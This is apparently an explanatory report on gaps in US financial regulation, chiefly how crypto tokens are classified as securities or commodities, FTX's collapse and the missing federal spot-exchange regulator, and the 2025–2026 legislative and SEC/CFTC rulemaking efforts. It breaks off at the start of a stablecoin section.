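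Since the end of 2024, banks with at least $10 billion of assets have had to sort their loans to nonbank financial firms into five groups, such as mortgage lenders, business lenders and private equity funds. The credit-rating agency Moody's put these loans at about $1.2 trillion in mid-2025, including about $300 billion to private credit firms. *Treasury moves to gut financial research office* puts lending to private credit entities at $410 billion to $540 billion. The two estimates may cover different lenders, but the $130 billion range in the second suggests that the data are rough.

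Supervisors can therefore see roughly how much each large bank lends to each kind of nonbank, but have much more trouble seeing where the money goes next. Two banks may lend to different funds that have both lent to the same company. The funds' loans rarely trade, so their reported values depend heavily on the managers' estimates. Advisers to private credit funds generally report to the SEC once a year and do not list every loan.

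Tricolor, a nonbank that made car loans to people with weak credit, went bankrupt in September 2025. Several banks had lent to it against those loans, and JPMorgan Chase alone lost about $170 million. Prosecutors later accused Tricolor's executives of pledging the same loans to more than one lender. Each bank had a list of its own collateral, but nobody routinely compared the lists.

The OFR could try to fill such gaps by demanding loan-level data, as it did for repo. The repo rule took nearly two years from the first proposal to the first reports, while the office was growing. The office plans to have ten people in its data centre in fiscal 2027, down from 29 in 2025.

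## Whether crypto tokens are securities or commodities

A crypto token is a unit of value on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Unlike private credit, tokens leave a public record of most transfers. But American agencies spent a decade disagreeing about how the law classified tokens, and therefore about who regulated their sale.

If a token is a security, the company selling it must register the sale with the SEC or qualify for an exemption, and a platform where it trades must generally register as a securities exchange. The CFTC regulates futures and swaps on a token that is only a commodity, but it does not license the spot market, where people buy the token itself. A token can also be both a security and a commodity, as Ginnie Mae certificates were.

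### The Howey test and an invented token

Securities law lists shares, bonds and notes by name. It also covers any "investment contract", which Congress left undefined. The Supreme Court defined the term in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946). Howey's company sold strips of a Florida citrus grove, mostly to visitors who knew nothing about farming. Most buyers also signed a contract under which a sister company tended the trees, sold the fruit and paid them a share of the profits. The Court held that the company was selling investment contracts, not merely land. Courts later applied the same reasoning to beavers, chinchillas and Scotch whisky, according to the SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026).

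Under the Howey test, an investment contract exists when someone invests money in a common enterprise and reasonably expects profits from the efforts of others. Suppose a start-up called Attic wants to build a network where people rent out spare disk space to customers who pay in Attic tokens. It has no working software yet, but it publishes a whitepaper that describes the project and gives a two-year timetable. It then sells 100 million tokens at 10 cents each to pay its programmers, and keeps another 100 million.

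The buyers' $10 million meets the first element, an investment of money. Goods or work would also have counted, since courts accept anything of value, but tokens that Attic gave away would fail this element. The buyers share a common enterprise because Attic pools their money in one project, so their tokens gain or lose value together. The SEC suggested in 2004 that this element was unnecessary, but accepted in 2026 that courts require it.

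The buyers also expect a profit. Nobody can store files on the network until it exists, so for now people would buy the tokens mainly because they expect the price to rise. Buying something to use it is different. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that shares in a New York housing cooperative were not securities, because residents bought them to get an apartment. Finally, the profit depends on the efforts of others, in this case Attic's programmers. Those efforts must be managerial work that determines whether the venture succeeds, not clerical work. The launch therefore meets every part of the test.

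Two years later, the network works. Thousands of unrelated people run its computers, the code is public, and Attic has done what it promised. Someone who buys $20 of tokens to store photographs is a customer. A buyer of $2,000 of tokens may still hope for a profit, as buyers of silver do, but the price now depends mainly on demand for storage. But if Attic still employs most of the programmers and advertises its next upgrade, buyers may reasonably be relying on it. The Howey test sets no fixed point at which that reliance ends.

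Resales are harder to classify. Suppose Ana, who bought at launch, sells 1,000 tokens on a trading platform for 30 cents each while Attic is still building. The buyer is Ben, a stranger. His $300 goes to Ana, and he has no contract with Attic. This wouldn't matter with shares, because the law names them as securities, whoever sells them. But an investment contract is an arrangement, and a resale can transfer the asset without the rest of the arrangement. If one of Howey's customers had sold his strip to a farmer who wanted to pick his own fruit, the farmer would have bought only land. Ben, however, may have read the same whitepaper as Ana and be counting on the same programmers. Much of the litigation over crypto exchanges has been about whether a company's promises stay attached to its token when strangers trade it.

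### From Coinflip to the Gensler cases

In 2013, five years after a paper first described Bitcoin, developers began selling tokens to fund projects. The CFTC was the first to claim jurisdiction. In September 2015 it settled with Coinflip, a small firm that had matched buyers and sellers of bitcoin options without registering. The CFTC had authority over those options only if bitcoin was a commodity, so it found in its order that bitcoin and other virtual currencies were commodities. Because Coinflip settled, no court tested the finding, but a federal judge in Brooklyn reached the same conclusion in another case in 2018.

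The SEC first set out its view in July 2017, in a report on The DAO, an investment fund that ran largely on software. In spring 2016 The DAO had sold about 1.15 billion tokens for ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, then worth about $150 million. Token holders were to vote on which projects to fund and share the returns. The SEC concluded that the tokens were investment contracts, a type of security. Holders could vote only on proposals that a group of curators had cleared, so they still depended on other people's efforts. The SEC brought no charges but warned that securities law could apply to other token sales.

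Such sales, known as initial coin offerings, raised billions of dollars in 2017 and 2018. Many of the projects failed, and some were frauds. In June 2018 William Hinman, who ran the SEC's corporation finance division, said in a speech that sales of a token might stop being securities transactions once its network was "sufficiently decentralized", and that current sales of ether were not securities transactions. Traders treated this as clearance for ether, but Hinman was speaking only for himself. In April 2019 SEC staff published a framework with dozens of factors to weigh, none of them decisive.

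In February 2020, SEC commissioner Hester Peirce pointed out that a network needs many token holders to become decentralized, but securities law made it hard for a company to distribute tokens widely before that happened. She proposed a three-year exemption, which the commission did not adopt.

Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from April 2021 to January 2025, saw no such gap. In 2022 he said that the vast majority of nearly 10,000 tokens were securities, and he urged firms to register. The SEC brought more than a hundred crypto cases during his term. In March 2023 the CFTC called ether a commodity in a suit against the exchange Binance, while New York's attorney general called it a security in a suit against another exchange, KuCoin. Both could have been legally correct, but the suits gave firms little guidance on whether to register. A month later Gensler declined to tell a House committee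 whether ether was a security or a commodity.

### Ripple, Terraform and Coinbase

Three judges in the same Manhattan courthouse then decided how Howey applied to tokens that the public bought on exchanges. The SEC had sued Ripple, a payments company that sold a token called XRP, in December 2020, before Gensler arrived. Judge Analisa Torres ruled in July 2023 that Ripple broke the law by selling about $729 million of XRP under written contracts to hedge funds and other institutions. Those buyers knew they were funding Ripple and had seen its claims about what it would do to raise the price.

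But Torres ruled that securities law did not cover the roughly $758 million of XRP that Ripple had sold through exchanges. Buyers there did not know who the seller was, and Ripple's sales had made up less than 1% of XRP trading since 2017. A buyer therefore could not know that the money would go to Ripple, and might be speculating on the crypto market in general. The result was odd, because securities law protected a hedge fund that bought directly from Ripple but not a member of the public who bought Ripple's XRP through an exchange on the same day. Torres answered that the test concerns what sellers led buyers to expect, not which buyers most need protection.

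Judge Jed Rakoff rejected her distinction less than three weeks later, in the SEC's fraud case against Terraform Labs, whose tokens had collapsed in May 2022. He wrote that Howey "makes no such distinction between purchasers". Terraform had told the public that its work would make the tokens more valuable, so a buyer on an exchange had as much reason to expect a profit as one who bought from the company.

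Differences between the cases explain part of the conflict. Torres ruled on evidence, while Rakoff at that stage had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true, and Terraform had advertised returns far more aggressively. But in December 2023 Rakoff ruled, this time on evidence, that Terraform's tokens were securities. The two judges also disagreed about the law, and one trial judge's decision does not bind another.

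The SEC's case against Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, concerned the resale of tokens. In June 2023, the SEC alleged that Coinbase was running an unregistered exchange because at least 13 of the tokens traded there, including Solana and Cardano, were securities. Coinbase replied that an investment contract requires an actual contract, and that buyers on its platform had none with the issuers. Judge Katherine Polk Failla let most of the case proceed in March 2024. She ruled that an investment contract does not require a formal contract, and she distinguished tokens from collectibles such as Beanie Babies because a token's value is tied to the network its developers build.

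In January 2025 Failla allowed Coinbase to ask the appeals court to decide the question before trial. The SEC, under new leadership, dropped the case in February, saying it did so to help reform its approach to crypto and not because of any view of the merits. In August Ripple and the SEC also dropped their appeals, leaving in place a $125 million penalty for the institutional sales. As a result, no appeals court settled the disagreement between Torres and Rakoff.

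### Was the law unclear, or did firms ignore it?

Gensler's defenders argue that the firms knew the law and found it inconvenient. The Howey test was over 70 years old when The DAO report applied it to tokens, and the Supreme Court had designed it to cover schemes that nobody had yet thought of. The SEC won most of its cases against companies that sold tokens to raise money. In 2020 one judge stopped the messaging company Telegram from delivering tokens that investors had paid $1.7 billion for, and another ruled against Kik, which had raised about $100 million. In 2019 the software company Blockstack used an existing exemption, Regulation A, to sell tokens to the public with the SEC's approval.

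Blockstack's experience also supports the industry's case, because the process took about ten months and reportedly cost about $2 million. The SEC later conceded much of the argument in *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026), acknowledging that its forms required facts that token buyers might not need and often omitted facts they did need. Some exemptions also limited resale for a year or admitted only wealthy buyers, which makes it hard for a network to gain users. According to Charltons Quantum, Paul Atkins, who became chairman in April 2025, accused the earlier commission of "disingenuous offers to 'come in and register'".

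Exchanges had a worse problem than issuers. Coinbase could have applied to be a securities exchange, but it could then have listed only tokens whose issuers had registered, and almost none had. A securities exchange may also admit only brokers and dealers as members, but Coinbase's customers traded directly. Coinbase petitioned the SEC for rules in July 2022, and the SEC refused in December 2023. In January 2025 an appeals court ruled that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal, but did not order it to write rules. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce calculated in 2023 that the agency would need nearly 400 years to work through the disputed tokens one case at a time.

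Each side is right about a different kind of sale. From 2017 onwards, a start-up that published a detailed plan and sold tokens to pay for it had ample warning that securities law might apply. The law was much less clear about resale and about networks that already worked, as the disagreement between Judges Torres and Rakoff shows. The shortage of workable rules helps explain why even firms with good lawyers stayed unregistered, though it does not excuse fraud.

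### The interpretation of March 17, 2026

The SEC replaced its staff's 2019 framework with a formal interpretation on March 17, 2026. The CFTC joined it, promising to apply the futures law consistently with the SEC's reading. The SEC and CFTC sorted tokens into five categories:

| Category | Meaning | Examples in the release | Security in itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital commodity | A token whose value comes from the operation of a working network and from supply and demand | Bitcoin, Ether, Solana, XRP | No |
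| Digital collectible | A token for collecting or use, linked to art, games, internet jokes and the like | CryptoPunks, the meme coin WIF | No |
| Digital tool | A token that does a practical job, such as a ticket or a membership | Ethereum Name Service domain names | No |
| Stablecoin | A token meant to hold a fixed value | None | Depends on its features; the GENIUS Act will exclude coins from licensed issuers |
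| Digital security | A share, bond or other security in the form of a token | None | Yes |

The SEC named 16 digital commodities. Besides the four in the table, they are Aptos, Avalanche, Bitcoin Cash, Cardano, Chainlink, Dogecoin, Hedera, Litecoin, Polkadot, Shiba Inu, Stellar and Tezos. It chose them because futures on each already traded on a CFTC-regulated exchange, though a token can qualify without such futures. In a footnote, it added two tokens without such futures, Algorand and LBRY Credits.

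The last of these is surprising because in November 2022 the SEC won a ruling that LBRY, a video-sharing company that later shut down, had sold its credits as securities. The two positions are compatible only because the SEC now separates a token from the way someone sells it. A token that is not a security can still be the subject of an investment contract, just as Howey's land was. The law firm Chapman writes in *No Longer the Securities and Everything Commission* (2026) that courts have consistently held this. Courts have largely agreed that the transaction matters, but they have disagreed about which transactions on an exchange qualify as investment contracts.

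Under the interpretation, an investment contract requires promises from the issuer, or someone it has authorized, that reach buyers before or during the sale. Specific promises are more likely to create a reasonable expectation of profit. Attic's whitepaper, with its timetable, staff and budget, would probably create one, but a vague promise without milestones or funding probably would not.

Attic's promises can survive resale, so Ana's sale to Ben is still a securities transaction as long as buyers would reasonably expect Attic to keep working on the network. This is closer to Rakoff's view than to Torres's, because buying anonymously on an exchange doesn't by itself remove the issuer's promises. Ana could probably use a standing exemption for ordinary investors, but the platform would be dealing in a security.

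The token separates from the investment contract once Attic has done what it promised. If Attic promised a "decentralized" network, it has to deliver one that meets its own definition of the word. The token also separates if Attic publicly abandons the project, or if it is silent for so long that no buyer could still expect it to finish. Attic would remain liable for any earlier fraud or for failing to register the original sale.

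Industry groups such as the Digital Chamber welcomed the approach, while others criticized it, according to Carlton Fields' *SEC's Crypto Interpretive Guidance*. One serious objection is that the approach rewards issuers for saying less, even though the SEC encouraged them to describe their plans in detail. If Attic publishes a budget and a timetable, it must register or find an exemption. If a rival makes only vague promises, its tokens may fall outside securities law altogether, leaving the SEC unable to police fraud involving them. Buyers who know the least about a project would then have the least protection.

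The objection has limits. Many investors won't fund a project that tells them nothing, and prosecutors and the CFTC can still pursue fraud in a commodity. Courts may also infer promises from conduct. In the LBRY case, the judge reasoned that buyers would expect the company to work to raise the tokens' value because it held so many itself, even if it had never said it would. Attic's rival would probably keep a large share of its tokens too.

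That reasoning would matter because the SEC's interpretation does not bind courts. It explains how the agency reads Howey and will use its enforcement powers, but Howey remains the law. Venable's *New Paradigm for Crypto Assets* (2026) adds that the interpretation does not settle how state securities laws treat tokens.

### Regulation Crypto Assets

The interpretation gave issuers a way out of securities law but did not make it easier to raise money while they were still building their projects. On August 18, 2026, the SEC proposed rules to make fundraising easier at that stage. The rules would apply when a token that is not itself a security is sold under an investment contract. The fact sheet for the SEC's *Regulation Crypto Assets* summarizes the two exemptions from registration they contain.

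The "startup exemption" would let an issuer raise up to $5 million, one time only, over up to four years. The issuer would have to file public notices at the start and end of the period and give buyers a description of the project, but it would not need to publish financial statements. Anyone could buy, according to Skadden's *SEC’s Regulation Crypto Assets Is a Major Step Toward Clarity* (2026).

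The "fundraising exemption", modelled partly on Regulation A, would let issuers raise up to $20 million a year in its lower tier and $75 million in its upper tier. Both tiers would require financial statements and continuing reports, and the upper tier would also require an audit. Buyers who do not meet the SEC's wealth or income tests could invest up to 10% of their yearly income or net worth, whichever is greater. A buyer who earns $60,000 and has a net worth of $20,000 could invest up to $6,000. Attic's $10 million sale is too big for the startup exemption but would fit the lower fundraising tier.

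The proposal also includes a safe harbor, which guarantees an issuer a legal result if it meets set conditions. Once Attic had finished or permanently stopped the work it promised, it could file a form certifying this, with a supporting analysis, and certifying that it planned no new promises of the same kind. The SEC would then treat the investment contract as over. Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes “Regulation Crypto Assets”* (2026) notes that this would take effect on filing, without staff review, and that private plaintiffs and states could still argue in court that a security existed. The SEC could later challenge a false certificate, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings* (2026).

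Self-certification saves time, but it leaves the initial decision to the issuer, which benefits most from it. An issuer that abandons its project could use the safe harbor as easily as one that succeeds. The abandoned project's buyers would keep any claims they had over the original sale, but the SEC would no longer treat their tokens as subject to securities law.

The proposal would also preempt, or override, state registration requirements for securities. States can normally require companies to register securities sold to their residents, but Congress lets the SEC override those requirements for sales to "qualified purchasers". The SEC would define that term to cover buyers under either exemption. Montana and Massachusetts challenged a similar definition for Regulation A and lost in 2016, so this part of the proposal may well survive a lawsuit. Resales between investors would also be exempt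 from state registration as long as the issuer kept up its filings. States could still prosecute fraud.

The proposal leaves "investment contract" undefined, so Howey would still decide who needs an exemption, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed SEC Regulation Crypto Assets* explains. Davis Polk points out that exchanges and brokers would also get no exemption for handling a token before its issuer files the certificate. Attic could sell to Ana legally, but the platform where she met Ben would face much the same registration problem that Coinbase had.

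Comments on the proposal were due by October 20, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Sets Oct. 20 Deadline for Comments on Crypto Offering Plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *Ripple Urges SEC to Finalize Crypto Proposal With Trading Clarifications* (2026) reports that Ripple urged the SEC to finish the rules, while Public Citizen wanted it to withdraw them. In late November, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen asked the SEC to withdraw two crypto measures, saying they could weaken investor protection and open loopholes, according to Ishtiaque's *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight* (2026). The comment file for the SEC's *Regulation Crypto Assets* also lists letters from Nasdaq, community banks and the investor advocacy group Better Markets. SEC staff were still meeting one of the commenters in November, and the rules remained a proposal at the end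 of the month.

### How long an agency's position lasts

In June 2023 the SEC told a court that Solana and Cardano were securities. In March 2026 it issued an interpretation that listed both as digital commodities. The networks may have changed somewhat in between, but the statute and the Supreme Court's test had not. The main change was in the SEC's leadership. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, by the law firm Cahill, links the interpretation to the agency's "materially changed regulatory posture" under Chairman Paul Atkins.

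A later commission could reverse some of these decisions more easily than others. Hinman's speech was not legally binding. The March interpretation took effect without public comment, so a new majority could withdraw it the same way. The dismissal of the Coinbase case bars the SEC from bringing the same claims again, but not from suing over what Coinbase does later.

A final rule would be harder to undo. To repeal it, the SEC would have to propose the repeal, take comments and give reasons that could survive a lawsuit. MetLife's victory over the Financial Stability Oversight Council shows that courts enforce the duty to give reasons. The Securities Act also protects anyone who followed an SEC rule in good faith, even if the SEC later rescinds it, but it is less certain that this protection extends to an interpretation. EconoTimes reports that Chainlink, the company behind one of the named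 tokens, and four partners have asked the SEC to write the digital commodity framework into a binding rule.

Courts could reject the SEC's interpretation even if future commissions keep it. Buyers can sue issuers without the SEC, and since 2024 judges have had to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. If one appeals court agreed with Rakoff, or read vague promises more strictly than the SEC does, much of the industry could no longer be able to rely on the interpretation.

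Atkins has said that only Congress can provide a durable framework. The CLARITY Act, a bill to divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC, would write one into law, but Congress had not passed it by October 2026. Without a statute, issuers with long projects have to plan for the possibility that a later SEC might change the rules. An issuer that began a four-year startup period in 2027 could still be building its network in 2031, two years into the next president's term.

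## FTX and the missing federal regulator for spot crypto exchanges

No federal agency licenses the exchanges where people buy tokens that are only commodities. The CFTC can sue anyone who commits fraud or manipulates prices in this spot market, but it otherwise generally lacks full ("plenary") authority there, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *CFTC Charts Federal Path for Retail Crypto Transactions and Cryptoasset Markets* (2026). The CFTC cannot decide who may run an ordinary spot exchange, routinely inspect its books or order it to keep customers' money separate from its own, so the agency tends to act after the money is gone.

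The futures laws were written with crops in mind. A miller who buys wheat takes it away, but crypto customers often leave their coins with the exchange, which records each balance in its own ledger, so the exchange is a marketplace, a broker and a custodian at once. American exchanges must register with the Treasury, which looks for money laundering, and most hold state money transmission licences.

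The first bitcoin exchanges opened in 2010. In February 2018 the CFTC's chairman, Christopher Giancarlo, told the Senate Banking Committee that his agency had no power to supervise spot platforms. On October 3, 2022, the Financial Stability Oversight Council asked Congress to give a federal regulator rulemaking power over spot markets in tokens that are not securities. FTX, one of the world's largest crypto exchanges, went bankrupt less than six weeks later.

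### How FTX lost its customers' money

Sam Bankman-Fried founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and co-founded FTX in 2019. FTX's main company was registered in Antigua, and its managers worked from Hong Kong and later the Bahamas. Americans were supposed to use a smaller affiliate, FTX US. In January 2022 investors valued FTX at $32 billion.

At first FTX had no bank account of its own, so it told customers to wire dollars to accounts that Alameda controlled. FTX credited the customers in its ledger, but Alameda kept the cash and spent much of it.

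Alameda could also borrow from the exchange on terms nobody else had. FTX let customers trade with borrowed money, and its software automatically sold a customer's holdings when their value fell too close to that of the loan. If a customer put up $100 and borrowed another $100 to buy bitcoin, FTX would sell the bitcoin well before its price halved. Bankman-Fried had his programmers exempt Alameda from these sales and let its balance fall below zero, eventually by as much as $65 billion. When Alameda's bets lost money, other customers' deposits covered the loss.

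Crypto prices fell sharply in the spring of 2022, and Alameda's lenders wanted their money back. Alameda repaid them with billions of dollars that belonged to FTX's customers. On November 2, the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token FTX had created. Four days later, the head of Binance, a rival exchange, said it would sell its FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw billions of dollars from FTX. It stopped paying withdrawals on November 8 and filed for bankruptcy on November 11.

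Unlike a bank, FTX had told customers that their coins remained theirs, so it should have been able to pay everyone on the same day, but the run exposed an earlier loss.

In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy. Judge Lewis Kaplan later sentenced him to 25 years in prison and put customers' losses at $8 billion. Nearly all of the missing money belonged to customers of the offshore exchange. FTX US was also short of liquid crypto, but by much less, according to the managers who took over in the bankruptcy.

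Those managers recovered more than most people expected, partly because some of Alameda's investments had risen sharply in value. A stake in the AI company Anthropic sold for about $1.3 billion. Under the plan that the bankruptcy court approved in October 2024, customers with claims of up to $50,000 were to receive about 119% of what FTX had owed them. But the court valued claims at the low prices of November 2022. A customer who had held one bitcoin had a claim of about $16,900 and received roughly $20,000 in February 2025, enough to buy about a fifth of a bitcoin at the price then of about $95,000.

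### LedgerX, Japan and the Bahamas

FTX US had bought LedgerX, a small exchange and clearinghouse for crypto derivatives, in October 2021. LedgerX was registered with the CFTC, whose rules required it to keep customers' property separate from its own. It stayed out of the bankruptcy, and its customers kept their money. Rostin Behnam, then the CFTC's chairman, told the Senate Agriculture Committee in December 2022 that segregation had worked as intended. The bankruptcy managers sold LedgerX the following year for about $50 million.

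The comparison makes CFTC oversight look somewhat better than it was. LedgerX was tiny next to FTX, and its customers had to put up the full value of their trades, so it had no loans that could go bad. Segregation rules had also failed at other CFTC-registered firms. The broker MF Global collapsed in 2011 with about $1.6 billion missing from customer accounts. A year later, the founder of another broker, Peregrine Financial, confessed to forging bank statements for almost 20 years, which left a shortfall of more than $200 million. Regulators then began getting balances directly from the banks, which makes such forgery much harder.

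FTX Japan is a closer comparison because it was a spot exchange. Japan had licensed such exchanges since 2017 and required them to keep customers' assets separate from their own, mostly in offline storage. FTX Japan's customers could withdraw their money again from February 2023, while customers of the main exchange waited another two years. The Bahamas had also registered FTX's local company in 2021 under a law written for crypto exchanges, but the Bahamian regulator did not freeze the company's assets until November 10, 2022, two days after FTX had halted withdrawals. Licensing protected customers where the regulator had made the exchange keep their assets out of its owners' reach.

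### What an American licence could have changed

A federal spot regulator with strict custody rules would probably have protected FTX US customers, based on the evidence from Japan. It would have done much less for everyone else, because an American licence for FTX US would not have covered the Antiguan company that served foreign customers from its base in the Bahamas. The regulator might have asked about Alameda, an affiliate, as a condition of the licence, but Bankman-Fried was already lying to lenders and investors and could have lied to an examiner too.

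Supporters of a federal licence argue more broadly that clear rules at home would have kept more trading within reach of American law. This is plausible for honest firms that moved abroad because they could not get a licence, but much less plausible for FTX, whose main attraction was leverage (trading with borrowed money) that American exchanges could not easily offer the public.

The SEC under Gary Gensler considered most tokens securities, so it disputed that a regulator was missing. If it was right, securities law already required most exchanges to register and keep customers' assets separate from their own. The failure would then have been one of enforcement, and the SEC would share the blame because it had not sued FTX before the collapse. But even Gensler accepted that bitcoin was not a security, so on his own reading the SEC had no jurisdiction over an exchange that listed only bitcoin.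 The CFTC could not license such an exchange either.

### FTX's campaign for a CFTC bill

Bankman-Fried wanted Congress to close this gap, and in February 2022 he testified to the Senate Agriculture Committee in favour of giving the CFTC a larger role. That August the committee's leaders, Democrat Debbie Stabenow and Republican John Boozman, introduced the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, which Bankman-Fried lobbied for. It would have made spot exchanges register with the CFTC, hold customers' assets separately and pay fees to fund their supervision. Prosecutors later said he had used more than $100 million of customers' money for political donations in the 2022 election cycle.

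FTX also asked the CFTC to let LedgerX offer leveraged futures directly to the public, without the brokers that normally stand between customers and a clearinghouse. Software would monitor accounts around the clock and sell losing positions automatically. Behnam told senators that he and his staff had met Bankman-Fried's team ten times in 14 months, mostly about this application. FTX withdrew the application in the week of the bankruptcy.

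The bill's custody rules were much like those that protected LedgerX's customers, but critics took FTX's support as proof that the bill was weak. That support is better evidence of what FTX hoped to gain than of how the rules would have worked. Bankman-Fried certainly stood to gain, since federal registration would have made FTX US look respectable. Many in the industry also thought the bill would burden FTX's competitors in decentralized finance, or DeFi, where people trade through software instead of through a company. The bill lapsed in January 2023 without a committee vote.

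### From FIT21 to the Senate vote of September 2026

The House passed a broader bill, FIT21, by 279 votes to 136 in May 2024, with 71 Democrats in favour. It would have given the CFTC authority over the spot market in tokens whose networks were sufficiently decentralized, left many others with the SEC, and required exchanges to register. Gensler opposed it, warning that it would create new gaps and remove protections investors already had. The Senate did not vote on it.

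Its successor, the CLARITY Act, passed the House by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025. Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, a summary on a legislative database, lists registration regimes for exchanges, brokers and dealers; rules on separating customers' assets; a process for moving oversight of a token from the SEC to the CFTC once its network is "mature"; and an exemption for some DeFi activity.

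Supporters argued that crypto needed rules that would outlast a change of president. Ryan VanGrack, vice chair of Coinbase, said that tens of millions of Americans held products that "don't have clear regulatory oversight", according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). His point was strongest for exchanges, where federal law had an obvious gap.

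Opponents objected more to the bill's terms than to having a federal regulator. They considered its safeguards too weak and thought that giving most of the control to the CFTC was too convenient for the industry. Industry executives denied that they were trying to avoid scrutiny. In 2025 the CFTC's budget was about a sixth of the SEC's. Congress could give the CFTC more money, but if the agency had too few examiners, its licences might reassure customers without protecting them.

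Other disputes had little to do with custody. According to *CLARITY Act Stalls* (Mathew, 2026), the bill missed a July 4 target for signing because of disagreements over ethics rules, DeFi and payments to stablecoin holders. The ethics dispute was over whether to stop the president and other officials from profiting from crypto businesses, which was a pressing question because President Trump's family owned several. On the eve of the Senate vote, *Senate Clarity Act Vote Tees Up Crypto Collision With Traditional Finance* (PYMNTS, 2026) said the main fights were over crypto's involvement with banks.

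The Senate version had grown to more than 600 pages. On September 15, 2026, a procedural motion that needed 60 votes failed, 49 to 50. NPR attributed the defeat to entrenched Democratic opposition. A bill that dealt only with custody and registration might have won more support, but the industry also wanted lasting limits on the SEC, and combining the two gave opponents more to reject. The bill was still stalled in mid-November and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers agree on a text first.

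### The CFTC's plan to use its power over leverage

Michael Selig, the CFTC's chairman since December 2025, had prepared for this outcome. In August he told staff to explore what the agency could do without a new law, according to Orrick's *CFTC chairman directs staff to explore crypto asset market structure rules* (2026). On October 5 the CFTC published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an early request for comment that contains no rule text.

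In a speech that day at Fordham University's law school, Selig said that entrepreneurs had spent years unsure whether American markets had a place for them. "We are giving them an answer," he added (Lang and Shakil, *US commodities regulator proposes new federal crypto oversight rules*, 2026). He also called the notice "just the beginning" of addressing gaps in the market (WilmerHale, *CFTC Seeks Input on Crypto Asset Regulatory Framework*, 2026).

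The plan rests on a section of the futures law that Congress extended to commodities generally in 2010, to stop dealers from passing off futures-like bets on metals and other goods as ordinary sales to the public. If a retail customer buys a commodity with borrowed money, the CFTC can treat the sale as a futures contract, which must take place on an exchange it regulates. Sales are exempt if the seller makes "actual delivery" within 28 days. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC’s Spot Trading Crypto Initiative and Request for Comment* (2025) notes that the CFTC had already used the section in several crypto enforcement cases. In 2025 the agency also invited existing futures exchanges to list leveraged spot trades under the same section, according to Katten's *CFTC Launches Listed Spot Crypto Trading Initiative*.

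The October notice would broaden the section's reach in two ways. The law covers sales "offered" with leverage, and the CFTC's preliminary view is that an exchange makes such an offer by including loan terms in its standard documents, so the law would still cover a sale to a customer who declines the loan and pays in full. The CFTC also suggests that actual delivery of crypto may require the customer to get the private keys, the secret codes that control the coins, so an entry in the exchange's own ledger would not be enough.

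Suppose a customer buys $1,000 of bitcoin:

| How the customer buys | Would the plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Borrows $500 and leaves the coins as collateral | Yes |
| Pays in full on an exchange that offers loans, and leaves the coins there | Yes |
| Pays in full on the same exchange, and moves the coins to a private wallet within 28 days | No |
| Pays in full on an exchange that offers no loans, and leaves the coins there | No |

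Customers in the second and fourth rows run the same risk that the exchange will lose or steal their coins. Only one group's exchange would have a federal regulator, because the CFTC's power to regulate an exchange depends on leverage, not on who holds the asset. An exchange could end this oversight by no longer offering loans, though the CFTC could still pursue fraud in all four cases.

Exchanges that joined would register as a new type of venue, a "crypto asset market". They would need controls against manipulation and "proof of reserves", evidence that they hold the assets they claim. Such evidence is of little use unless it also covers what an exchange owes, since a count of FTX's coins alone would not have revealed Alameda's debt.

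Customers would have to trade through registered futures brokers, which would hold the coins bought with borrowed money. This is nearly the opposite of what FTX asked for in 2022. The safeguards would put a separate firm between the exchange and its customers' assets, and Adejumo (2026) describes them as shaped by FTX's collapse in *CFTC makes its biggest move yet to bring offshore crypto trading back*. But Morgan Lewis points out that the CFTC is also considering letting one group combine the exchange, the broker and the clearinghouse. This would save money but weaken the separation unless the rules on affiliates were strict.

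Selig calls the plan a "federal option" because exchanges could choose it instead of separate state licences. Daodu notes that only Congress can make every crypto exchange register, though the gap would narrow if the big platforms volunteered. FTX US might have volunteered because it was eager to offer leveraged trading. But an exchange with something to hide generally has good reason to stay out of an optional system.

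The plan may also face a lawsuit. Law360's *CFTC Outlines Creative Path To Crypto Oversight* calls it a "creative use" of the 2010 law and reports that experts expect states to scrutinize it. The law's text gives the CFTC some support, since it covers offers of leverage "even if not entered into". A court might still doubt that Congress meant a clause in an exchange's paperwork to turn a fully paid purchase into a futures contract. The CFTC has a stronger case on delivery, because a federal appeals court held in a 2019 precious metals case that actual delivery requires the transfer of "some meaningful degree of possession or control".

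Comments on the notice are due by December 14, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Says Major Derivatives Exchanges May Add Spot Crypto Trading* (2026). The CFTC would then have to propose rules and take comments again before adopting them, so the gap in spot market regulation remains four years after FTX failed. On December 3 the agency proposed stronger protections for retail customers in derivatives markets, citing their rapid growth, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment on Rule Amendments to Strengthen Retail Trader Protections* (2026).

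### Empty seats at both commissions

The CFTC and the SEC are each supposed to have five commissioners, no more than three from one party. When Selig took office in December 2025, he was the CFTC's only commissioner. The SEC had three commissioners, all Republicans, after its last Democrat, Caroline Crenshaw, left in January 2026.

The vacancies became part of the argument over the CLARITY Act. Democrats negotiating the bill wanted members of their own party at both agencies before Congress gave them more power. The bill left many details to later rules, so who wrote those rules mattered almost as much as what the bill said.

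A commission with only one member can still lawfully adopt rules, and can do so quickly. But the sole commissioner does not have to persuade any colleagues, and there is no one to publish a dissent that might expose a weak argument before a court does.

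## Stablecoins and the bank supervisors

Congress closed one gap in crypto regulation with the GENIUS Act of July 2025, which created federal licences for stablecoin issuers. Tether, the first widely used stablecoin, had gone on sale eleven years earlier. Before the act passed, one large stablecoin had collapsed and another had briefly lost its peg to the dollar, for different reasons.

### How a reserve-backed coin works

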